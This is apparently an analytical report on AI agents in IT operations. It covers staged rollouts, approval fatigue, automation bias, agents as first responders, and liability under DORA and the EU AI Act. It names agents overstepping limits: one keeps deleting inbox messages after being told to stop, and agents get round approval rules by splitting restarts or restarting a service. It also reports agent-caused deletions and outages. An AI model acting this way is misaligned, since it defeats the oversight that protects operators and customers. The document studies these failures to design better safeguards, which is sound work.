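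A rollback can also remove good changes made since the bad one, including security patches. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect this to happen more often as AI speeds up programming. They recommend switches that turn off one feature without replacing the whole program, and AI tools that quickly write a correction for the faulty part. The switch is usually safer because engineers can test it in advance, while a hurried correction is another new change that needs its own canary. Removing a cumulative Windows update likewise reopens the flaws it fixed.

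A computer that can't start may be unable to undo anything. Microsoft's quick machine recovery feature can deliver a fix to Windows computers that can no longer start after a large-scale fault. Administrators can approve such fixes one by one or let them install automatically. Once a fix exists, this could spare technicians many visits.

### Latent defects and urgent patches

A staged rollout reveals a fault only if the conditions that trigger it occur while the company is waiting between rings. The defect behind the Microsoft 365 outage passed a gradual release, and by the time it did harm it was too old to roll back quickly. Another week between rings would not have helped, but deliberately running a few servers at their limit might have, if they had been the same kind of machine as the live ones. However, Google cautions that artificial traffic may not reproduce shifts in real demand or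 the data that a service builds up in use.

Urgent patches leave little time for a staged rollout. Microsoft lets administrators bypass their normal update policy to deploy a critical security fix at once. Emergency patches can also skip most of the rings without anyone choosing this. According to Microsoft's *Windows quality updates*, an emergency patch goes out the same day to every ring whose waiting period for the monthly update has already passed. If one appears six days after the monthly update, the first three rings in the table above, 7,000 of the 20,000 machines, receive it together with no canary before them.

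A company can keep the rings but shorten the wait after each one. It might patch 100 varied machines and watch them for an hour, then patch 3,000 and watch for four hours, and then do the rest. If a fault appears immediately on 5% of machines, the first hour has a 99.4% chance of revealing it. CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed Windows computers so quickly that a handful of test machines would probably have exposed it. The short schedule will miss faults that take days to appear, but it delays the patch by only five hours. At the higher attack risk in the earlier example (a 0.2% chance per day of a $5 million loss), that delay adds about $2,000 in expected losses.

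## What people can and cannot oversee

Even an emergency patch needs people. An administrator approves it before it reaches the first 100 machines, and needs time and good information to do so. Someone then watches those machines for an hour and has to notice trouble while there is still time to stop it. If the patch breaks something the agent can't repair, engineers take over. They need practice, and they have to understand a system that other people or agents have been changing.

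### The cost of approving everything

An approval gate holds an action until an authorised person or check allows it. If a company's agents propose 500 changes a day and each takes three minutes to review, reviewing them all takes 25 hours, which is more than three full-time reviewers could do in a day even if they did nothing else. A single reviewer working eight hours without a break would have about 58 seconds for each change.

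Engineers can't spend all day on approvals. LeadDev's *Orchestrate a team of agents to reduce on-call burden* (2026) reports that Google's SRE teams aim to limit on-call work to 25% of an engineer's time to prevent burnout. If a company applied the same limit to approvals, it would need 13 engineers to share the 25 hours.

Three minutes is enough for an approver only if the request includes which systems the action will change, the evidence for it, and how to reverse it. A request to "restart db-3" contains almost none of this. A better request would include the facts that db-3 is one of five database servers, that all five are running and three must stay up, that db-3's memory use has risen for two hours, and that a restart will cancel any transactions in progress.

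Many requests are closer to the first kind. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and finds that flaws in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent acted without a prompt, often because the user had switched prompts off. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows every command in the script.

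Even a clear description of an action may not be enough for a person to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information they need may be somewhere else. Grigorev knew what "destroy" did when he approved the command that deleted his course database, but he didn't know that the list of things to destroy had changed.

### Why approval becomes routine

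Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest published experiment on approving agents' commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission prompt with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each change would reach the fiftieth in two and a half hours.

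Anthropic's automated check, a language model that reviews each command, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that the check allowed, so adding a tired human reviewer to the automated one would have raised the total only to 943, or 89.6%.

The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer responsible for a live service. Anthropic also has an interest in the result because it sells the automated alternative. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that confirmation fatigue is real but notes that the check still missed 11% of the commands.

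Data from real use suggest the same thing. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But 62% of users have at some point either turned permission prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Users reject 39% of plans, however. Some rejections must be matters of taste, but people do at least seem to read a plan before answering.

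In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) got better results from people who approved every action. The experiment had 113 participants without a software background each supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved each action, another had a model review them, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

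The group with standing rules blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than the group asked to approve each action. It apparently let through about 60%, compared with about 40% for the other group. Participants with standing rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the action came up, and then they usually said yes. They had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

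Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, and refusal was the right answer to more than a third of them, so participants had reason to stay alert. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among dozens of ordinary ones. A company's approver is in much the same position as the testers, and a more reliable agent makes it harder to stay alert, because the approver sees fewer bad proposals and has less reason to expect another.

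Past a certain point, sending people more requests to review could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who judges the first 25 requests perfectly and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer received all 125 actions in the test, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer received only the 64% of actions that looked riskiest. Because the simulation assumes this pattern of fatigue, it can't show how many requests would be safest to send to real people.

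### Experts and automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and discount evidence against it, can affect people even before they are tired. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

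People also follow advice they don't fully trust. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a group made up mostly of nurses trusted incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's errors when doing so took extra work. Approval gates can create the same problem, because approving an agent's action takes one click, while rejecting it may mean repairing the service by hand at night.

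*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with automation bias and four without. The four without it all tested experts on tasks from their own work, and the other studies that did this found much weaker bias. Many participants in the remaining studies were online workers with no stake in the answer. An engineer who approves changes to her own service may therefore do better than Anthropic's testers did. But the radiologists were experts too, and even the most experienced got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

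### Which actions need a person

A company can have its reviewers examine only actions that are irreversible or far-reaching, and leave the rest to fixed checks. If 20 of the 500 daily changes qualify, a reviewer can spend ten minutes on each and finish in three hours and 20 minutes. The table shows how this rule applies to three actions.

| Action | Can someone reverse it? | Reach | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
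| Move a meeting | Yes, usually in a minute | A few colleagues | No approval, but tell the attendees |
| Restart one failed server | No, but little remains to lose | One server, if the others can carry its load | No approval, but a program checks spare capacity first |
| Reboot every domain controller | Not until they start again | Everyone who signs in | Approval, and never all at once |

The meeting is the easiest case, although an exception makes sense when outside guests may already have booked flights. The rule needs some interpretation for restarts. Nobody can undo a restart, so a literal reading would send every one to an approver. It is more useful to ask whether an action might destroy something that still has value. Restarting a web server that has stopped responding destroys little, but restarting a database server may destroy unfinished transactions.

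Domain controllers are the servers that check passwords and permissions on a Windows network. If they all reboot together, employees can't sign in to many company systems until one comes back, and the administrators who would fix the problem may be locked out too. Before an agent reboots them, the approver should see a plan, including the order of the reboots, the wait after each and the controllers that will stay up. People seem to examine a plan more closely than a single command, according to Anthropic's figures.

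An agent could accidentally bypass the rule by restarting the domain controllers one after another, because each request looks like the restart of a single server and so doesn't trigger the approval requirement. The system enforcing the rule therefore has to take into account what the agent has already done, for example by requiring approval once a third of the controllers have restarted within an hour.

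*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends letting users specify whether they are denying one action or ruling out a whole approach. Otherwise, an agent told not to reboot the controllers might try to get the same result by restarting the service that runs on them.

Automated checks can also catch some actions with wide reach. Anthropic reports that its check stopped Claude from killing processes across roughly 2,000 containers on its own systems and from deleting training jobs that were using hundreds of processors. The company still advises customers to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

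### What Amazon required after its outages

A company also has to decide who approves. The radiologists' results are a reason to choose experienced reviewers, and Amazon reportedly did so after outages of its shopping site in early 2026. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* describes a briefing note, prepared for a meeting that March, that listed AI-assisted changes among the features of a "trend of incidents". In the note, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, wrote that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any such changes.

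*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites CNBC's report that Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the store. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, during which engineers had to get two reviews and document their changes before deploying them.

Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers don't need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. It also says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI tools, when an engineer followed advice drawn from an outdated wiki.

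The 90-day reset is compatible with Amazon's denial if the reset applied to every change, with or without AI help. The sign-off rule in the briefing note is harder to reconcile with the denial. Amazon may have dropped the rule before it took effect, or the note may have described it badly, but neither the company nor the newspapers explain the difference. AWS had separately made peer review mandatory for access to live systems after the Kiro incident.

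Requiring two reviews for every change would be easier to enforce than a special rule for AI-assisted changes, because nobody would have to establish how much an AI tool contributed. A senior engineer would have caught the bad advice only if they knew the wiki was out of date or checked it. Either rule also gives more review work to the people who are hardest for a company to replace.

### Watching and interrupting

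A person can let an agent work and interrupt it when something looks wrong, instead of approving each step. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic found that Claude Code users do this more as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while experienced users did so in around 9%. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

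Anthropic reads this as a change in how people supervise, not a loss of interest. That is plausible, but part of the increase may be mechanical, because someone who has switched approvals off has to interrupt to stop a command they could otherwise have refused. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up after ten. The data predate August 2026, when Anthropic made the automated check the default for many customers, so new users now start with fewer prompts.

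Of the reasons Claude identified for the interruptions, 32% were that users wanted to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were that Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The interruptions don't show how many mistakes users missed. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants who checked a detailed list of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports, from a preliminary study of 12 people, that users often don't realise their oversight has lapsed.

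Long jobs are especially hard to watch. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites experiments showing that when very little happens, even a highly motivated person can't keep watching for more than about half an hour. An alarm therefore has to do the watching, and somebody has to notice if the alarm fails.

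Bainbridge also argues that nobody can check each of a faster machine's decisions in real time. A person can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Interrupting an agent therefore works when it acts slowly enough for someone to see results before it finishes. At 200 machines an hour, an administrator who reacts in ten minutes can save most of the fleet. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, which was too fast for anyone to interrupt.

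Instructions also work only if the agent obeys them. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages from her inbox and carried on when she told it to stop. A halt switch therefore has to work from outside the agent.

### Taking over after a failure

Bainbridge studied people who supervised automated factories and aircraft, and her argument applies closely to on-call engineers. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people the ones they can't automate. Operators therefore lose the routine work that kept them in practice. Their skills fade, and they find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely need. But when the automation fails, something unusual has usually gone wrong, so operators need more skill than before.

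Suppose a team of six engineers handles 120 incidents a year, or 20 each. If an agent resolves 90% of them, 12 remain, and each engineer handles two a year. Those two are likely to be among the hardest, since the agent has resolved the rest.

An engineer who takes over from the agent also lacks a current picture of the system. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An engineer woken by the agent at four in the morning has to build that picture during the outage. Software engineers can reconstruct much of what happened from logs, which gives them an advantage over those plant operators, but reading logs takes time while customers wait.

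The loss of skill may take years to show. Bainbridge warned that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, whose skills later generations would not have. Today's on-call engineers also learned by repairing services themselves. If a company introduces agents now, its engineers will probably take over from them well at first, but that is little evidence of how well people hired in five years will do it.

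### Who should respond first

Two engineers disagreed about this in August 2026. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) argues that agents should answer every alert and page a person only for new problems they can't solve. He says companies set high alert thresholds because human attention is scarce. An agent could investigate thousands of weaker signals, such as a queue slightly longer than usual, before they become outages. It would then either fix the fault or propose a code change, with evidence, for an engineer to approve or reject. Tane is building a business, polylane, around this idea.

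Hochstein (2026) replied the next day in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. Hochstein expects agents to resolve many incidents, but worries about the one that is too complex for them. Tane assumes that an agent will recognise this and call for help, but Hochstein expects it to attempt a repair and make things worse, perhaps several times, before anyone joins in. The engineers would then have to understand the original fault, the agent's changes and how the two interact. They might also have to contend with agents that keep trying to help.

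Existing tests give some support to both Tane and Hochstein. Agents repaired most of the single faults in SREGym, as Tane would expect, but almost none of the overlapping faults in SRE-Marathon, which is closer to the bad day Hochstein describes. Neither test measured how engineers cope when they take over from an agent.

Tane suggests a trial in which an agent with read-only access investigates one noisy alert for two weeks and posts its conclusions before an engineer looks. The team counts how often people find something the agent missed. This is an easy and safe way to start, but it has two weaknesses. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes anchoring bias, which makes people more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Engineers should therefore write down their conclusions before reading the agent's. A two-week trial also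 has only about a 4% chance of including a severe incident if the company has one a year.

Average repair times won't settle the question either. Imagine 100 incidents that engineers would each resolve in an hour. Agents resolve 99 of them in ten minutes but turn the last into a 30-hour outage. The average repair time falls from 60 minutes to about 28, but the worst outage is 30 times as long. Tane's case would be much stronger if companies that use agents as first responders published a few years of incidents, including their worst, and these lasted no longer than incidents at similar companies without agents. Incident reports would support Hochstein if they described services that deteriorated after an agent's repairs and engineers who lost hours working out which symptoms the agent had caused.

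Companies can reduce the risk Hochstein describes without waiting for that evidence, for example by limiting how many attempts an agent gets. Anthropic's automated check returns to manual approval after it has blocked three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. A repair agent could similarly lose its permission to change anything after two failed repairs. As with the limits on a rollout, the agent should not have permission to change this limit.

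The decision to page someone can also follow a fixed rule, so that it doesn't depend on the agent recognising that it is stuck. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes a team at the company that uses Claude as first responder, with written criteria for waking an engineer, such as an error rate that stays above 2% for more than five minutes. Because Claude applies these criteria, ordinary monitoring software should page someone independently for the most serious alerts. The engineer can then start investigating while the agent makes its first attempt. This wakes people for some faults that the agent would have fixed alone, which is reasonable for a payment system but not for an internal photo gallery.

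Whoever takes over also needs a record of every change the agent made, in order, with the reason for each and its result. The record should be on a system that the outage can't disable. An engineer can then use it to reverse the agent's changes before looking for the original fault, or at least to tell which symptoms came first.

Drills can help people keep their skills. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. An on-call team could handle some minor incidents with the agent switched off, and rehearse a failure in which an agent has already made three wrong repairs. A team can't rehearse a fault it hasn't foreseen, so Bainbridge recommends teaching general strategies instead of fixed responses. She also observes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training,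 because people rarely have to step in. A four-hour drill every month would take a team of six 288 hours a year, and a manager may struggle to justify that when nobody has had to step in for months.

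## Who answers for an agent's decisions

After an outage, customers, regulators and the company's directors will ask who was responsible. Suppose a European bank uses an AI agent to patch its 20,000 computers. On a Tuesday morning, an employee in the security team tells it to get an urgent patch working on every machine by the end of the day. The bank normally restarts machines only on Sunday nights, but the patch's notice recommends restarting at once. The agent follows the notice and restarts every machine at ten o'clock, and customers can't use the branches or app for three hours.

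### What each party controlled

| Party | What it controlled | What could have prevented the outage | Its likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | The goal and the deadline | Telling the agent to wait for Sunday night | Nobody told her the agent could ignore the Sunday rule |
| Administrator | The agent's permissions | A limit of 200 machines an hour | The manager wanted the agent to patch the whole fleet |
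| Manager | Whether the agent could act without approval | Requiring approval for large restarts | The vendor advertised support for maintenance hours |
| Agent's vendor | The agent's tools and default settings | Enforcing maintenance hours in ordinary code | The bank could have switched on approvals |
| Model's developer | How the model handles conflicting instructions | Training it to ask when instructions conflict | It knew nothing about the bank's computers |
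| Cloud provider | The control plane that sent the command | A default cap on simultaneous restarts | It carried out an authorised command |

Each defence is partly true. A reasonable way to divide the blame is to ask who could have foreseen the outage and easily prevented it. Within the bank, that is first the manager, who decided that nobody would check the agent's restarts. But if the manager had approved access only to laptops and the administrator added the servers, more of the blame belongs to the administrator. The employee made an ordinary request, and a bank should make sure that one badly worded request can't close its branches. Calling such an outage user error, as Amazon did with Kiro, ignores the role of whoever chose the user's permissions.

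The agent has no row in the table because it can't compensate customers or lose its job.

### What contracts leave with the customer

A vendor that is to blame for a failure may not have to pay for all the damage. Contracts for business software commonly exclude lost profits and other indirect losses. They often cap the vendor's remaining liability at what the customer paid over the previous year, and make the customer responsible for permissions, backups and checking the AI's output. If the bank pays $100,000 a year for the agent and the outage costs it $2 million, such a cap would limit its claim to 5% of the loss, even if the vendor were entirely at fault.

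The cloud provider typically owes its customers credits when its service fails, but here the control plane worked. The bank may have no contract with the model's developer, since the vendor buys the model. A large bank can negotiate better terms, and some countries' courts won't enforce an exclusion that covers gross negligence.

Insurance may not fill the gap. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT that found significant gaps in standard policies. The report also found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, though from a low base, since few people used generative AI in 2021.

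### What a log must record

The bank can divide responsibility fairly only if it can reconstruct the decision. The table lists the minimum that a log of the Tuesday restart would need to include.

| Record | Entry for the restart | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The employee's exact words, with her name and the time, and the bank's standing instructions | Whether anyone asked for an immediate restart |
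| Data read | The patch notice and the maintenance calendar, as they were that morning | Whether the agent had seen the Sunday rule, and whether the notice contained a prompt injection |
| Model and version | The exact model, the version of the agent's software, and its settings | Whether a recent update changed the agent's behaviour |
| Permission used | The agent's own account, its right to restart every device, and who granted that right | Whether the administrator gave it more than the manager had approved |
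| Action | The command, the machines it reached, and the result on each | What happened, and in what order |
| Approval | The approver's name and what the request displayed, or the setting that made approval unnecessary | Whether a person had a real chance to object |

Ordinary IT logs usually contain the action and the account. The data the agent read is easier to lose because the software maker may edit its notice the next day, so the log should keep a copy. These copies may include personal data or passwords, so the bank has to restrict who can see them. The agent also shouldn't be able to edit its own log.

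Recording the model's version lets engineers repeat the decision. One repetition proves little, since a model can respond differently to the same material. But if the agent restarts the whole fleet at once in 30 of 100 repetitions, the bank knows that the fault is common and can test whether a correction removes it. If the agent never does, the fault may be rare, or the log may have missed something that influenced the decision. The bank can run this test only while the old version is still available, so its contract with the vendor should also cover access to old versions.

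### What EU law requires of banks now

The bank in the example must comply with the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers banks, insurance companies and investment firms (EUR-Lex, *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*) and has applied since 17 January 2025 (Eurlexa, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554*, 2022). A supplementary regulation, 2024/1774, sets out the detailed rules. Its article on changes (EUR-Lex) covers all changes to software, hardware, systems and security settings, and makes no exception for changes that an AI agent chooses.

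A financial firm must test each change, document its purpose and scope, and plan how to abort it or recover if it fails. The functions that approve changes must be independent of those that request and carry them out. The bank's agent planned and carried out the restart without independent approval, which looks like a breach. The rules let a firm assess and approve emergency changes afterwards, so the bank might reply that the patch was an emergency. But the rules also require adequate safeguards for such changes, and restarting 20,000 machines at once suggests the bank had few.

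The rule is less clear about who must approve a change and what counts as one. It requires independent functions but doesn't specify that a person must approve, so a bank might argue that a second AI system is enough, although two models may share the same errors. A restart that only clears a fault may not count as a change, because it alters no software. Here the restart was the last step in installing a patch, so the bank would struggle to argue that it was separate from the patch.

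Patching rules require firms to set deadlines for installing patches and to scan at least weekly for flaws in systems that support critical functions. A bank can also break the rules by patching too late, so the employee's hurry was not unreasonable.

Much of the log in the table above is already compulsory. Firms must log changes and access, protect the logs against tampering, and detect when logging fails. They must also grant access according to least privilege, restrict shared accounts as far as possible, and make sure that they can always identify which user took an action. This last duty is hard to meet when an agent uses an administrator's account. The logging rules don't mention an AI model's version or the material it read.

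After the outage, DORA, as published on EUR-Lex, requires the bank to record the incident and to identify and address its root cause. If the incident is major, the bank must also send its supervisor an initial notification, an intermediate report when the situation changes significantly, and a final report once it has analysed the cause. The criteria for a major incident include the number of clients affected, the length of the outage and its cost, so a three-hour failure of a bank's branches and app could well qualify. If a major incident affects clients' financial interests, the bank must tell them without undue delay.

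The bank can pay another company to file the reports, but it remains fully responsible for them and for handling the incident and its consequences. It therefore can't refer its supervisor to the vendor, though it can sue the vendor within any limits their contract sets.

### Whether a patching agent is high-risk under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts heavier duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include safety components used in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, such as cloud computing services and data centres. An ordinary patching agent almost certainly falls outside this class under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May.

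The draft sets two tests for such an agent. It must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, by reducing risks of physical harm to people or damage to property. An EU country must also have formally identified the organisation using it as critical. A patching agent fails the first test, because it protects software against attackers, and the draft excludes systems used solely for cybersecurity. The draft also excludes AI that manages trouble tickets or predicts a network's load, which suggests that most repair agents are excluded too. The Commission's example of a high-risk system controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre.

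An agent that patches those fire alarms is harder to classify. The draft includes AI that controls or supervises another system with a safety function, and a bad restart could silence the alarms. But classification depends on what the provider intends the system to do, and installing patches is not the same as supervising alarms. Adding a human approver wouldn't take a system out of the high-risk class. Splitting the work among several agents wouldn't either, because the Commission would assess linked agents together if they jointly serve a high-risk purpose.

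This test gives little weight to how many people an agent can affect. The class might exclude an agent that could disconnect every customer of a large cloud provider, even though it includes a fire alarm controller in one of the provider's buildings.

Even high-risk systems of this kind don't have to meet the new duties yet. Those duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the Act to postpone them. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for safety components in critical infrastructure.

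The Commission's interpretation could also change. It has promised final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). Even these won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledges.

The model's developer may have separate commitments under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers must assign four responsibilities among their staff: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring risk management, and providing assurance. These responsibilities concern systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models, so they wouldn't determine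 who answers for one bank's restart.

### The US banking agencies

US regulators have chosen not to give banks specific guidance on agents for now. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced their guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from relying on faulty models. OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies withdrew their 2011 guidance, so banks can't rely on it instead.

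This doesn't exempt agents from supervision. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the new guidance, but will if poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law. An American bank whose agent restarted every computer during working hours could therefore still face criticism, but it would have had less official advice on how to prevent the problem. In April the agencies planned to request information on AI models, including agents, which could lead to more specific guidance.

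### Voluntary guidance

Singapore launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* on 22 January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026) and updated it on 20 May. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, including agents they buy. NIST's proposed project on agents' identity and permissions is also advisory.

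*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) examines who can act on a risk when several agents interact. It distinguishes three situations: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations share agreed rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned the study and published it on 10 August. It makes no policy recommendations.

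All three deal with limits. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists assessing and bounding risks in advance as the first of the framework's four dimensions, so the bank should have set its limit on restarts before switching the agent on. NIST's project is narrower and deals with what an agent may access. Reid and colleagues are more concerned with where an organisation's control ends. If the bank's agent arranges maintenance hours with a payment company's agent, the bank can limit only its own agent and has to rely on shared rules for the other.

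Under Singapore's framework, organisations should make people "meaningfully accountable", which would be hard if an approver has only a minute for each request. Reid and colleagues describe approval checkpoints as a way to govern an agent's autonomy, but warn that agents may overwhelm human oversight before anyone can intervene. NIST's project is relevant to human approval mainly through permissions, since an agent without the right to restart servers has to ask someone who has it.

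The three differ most on records. NIST's work on identity would help a log show whether the agent or its user acted. In Singapore's framework, records fit best under technical controls and processes, another of its four dimensions. Reid and colleagues point out that agents may come to communicate in ways people can't follow, a problem that a complete log wouldn't solve.

### Whether agents need rules of their own

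The case for relying on existing rules is that a bad restart does the same harm whether a person or an agent orders it. DORA's requirements for testing, independent approval, least privilege and recovery don't mention AI, but they would have prevented or shortened the bank's outage. Malta's financial supervisor, the MFSA, already applies these requirements to AI. *ICT Change Management under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)*, which it published, tells firms to assess the risks of new technologies such as AI when managing changes. Detailed rules for agents could also go out of date quickly, and the US agencies gave a similar reason for leaving agents out of their guidance.

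One argument for separate rules is that the existing ones assume a firm knows when its software changes, but a vendor can replace the model behind an agent without changing anything on the bank's computers. DORA's rule on "all changes to software" might cover this, though the bank can't test the new model beforehand unless the vendor gives notice. The existing rules also deal mainly with one firm's systems. *New report on risks and controls for AI agents*, an announcement from Gradient Institute, where Reid and colleagues work, argues that a system of individually safe agents isn't necessarily safe, as with the patching and repair agents whose separate restarts stopped a database.

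Existing rules seem to cover most of the danger from a patching agent in a European bank. The gaps are specific enough to close by adding to those rules. The additions would require vendors to give notice before replacing a model, require a log of the model's version and the data it read, and state clearly whether one AI system can approve another's changes. A separate law for agents would be more useful where agents from different organisations interact, because no single company can enforce limits on all of them. DORA doesn't protect the customers of a retailer or a software company. Extending basic rules on testing and approving changes to those companies might prevent more outages than a law that applied only to AI agents.
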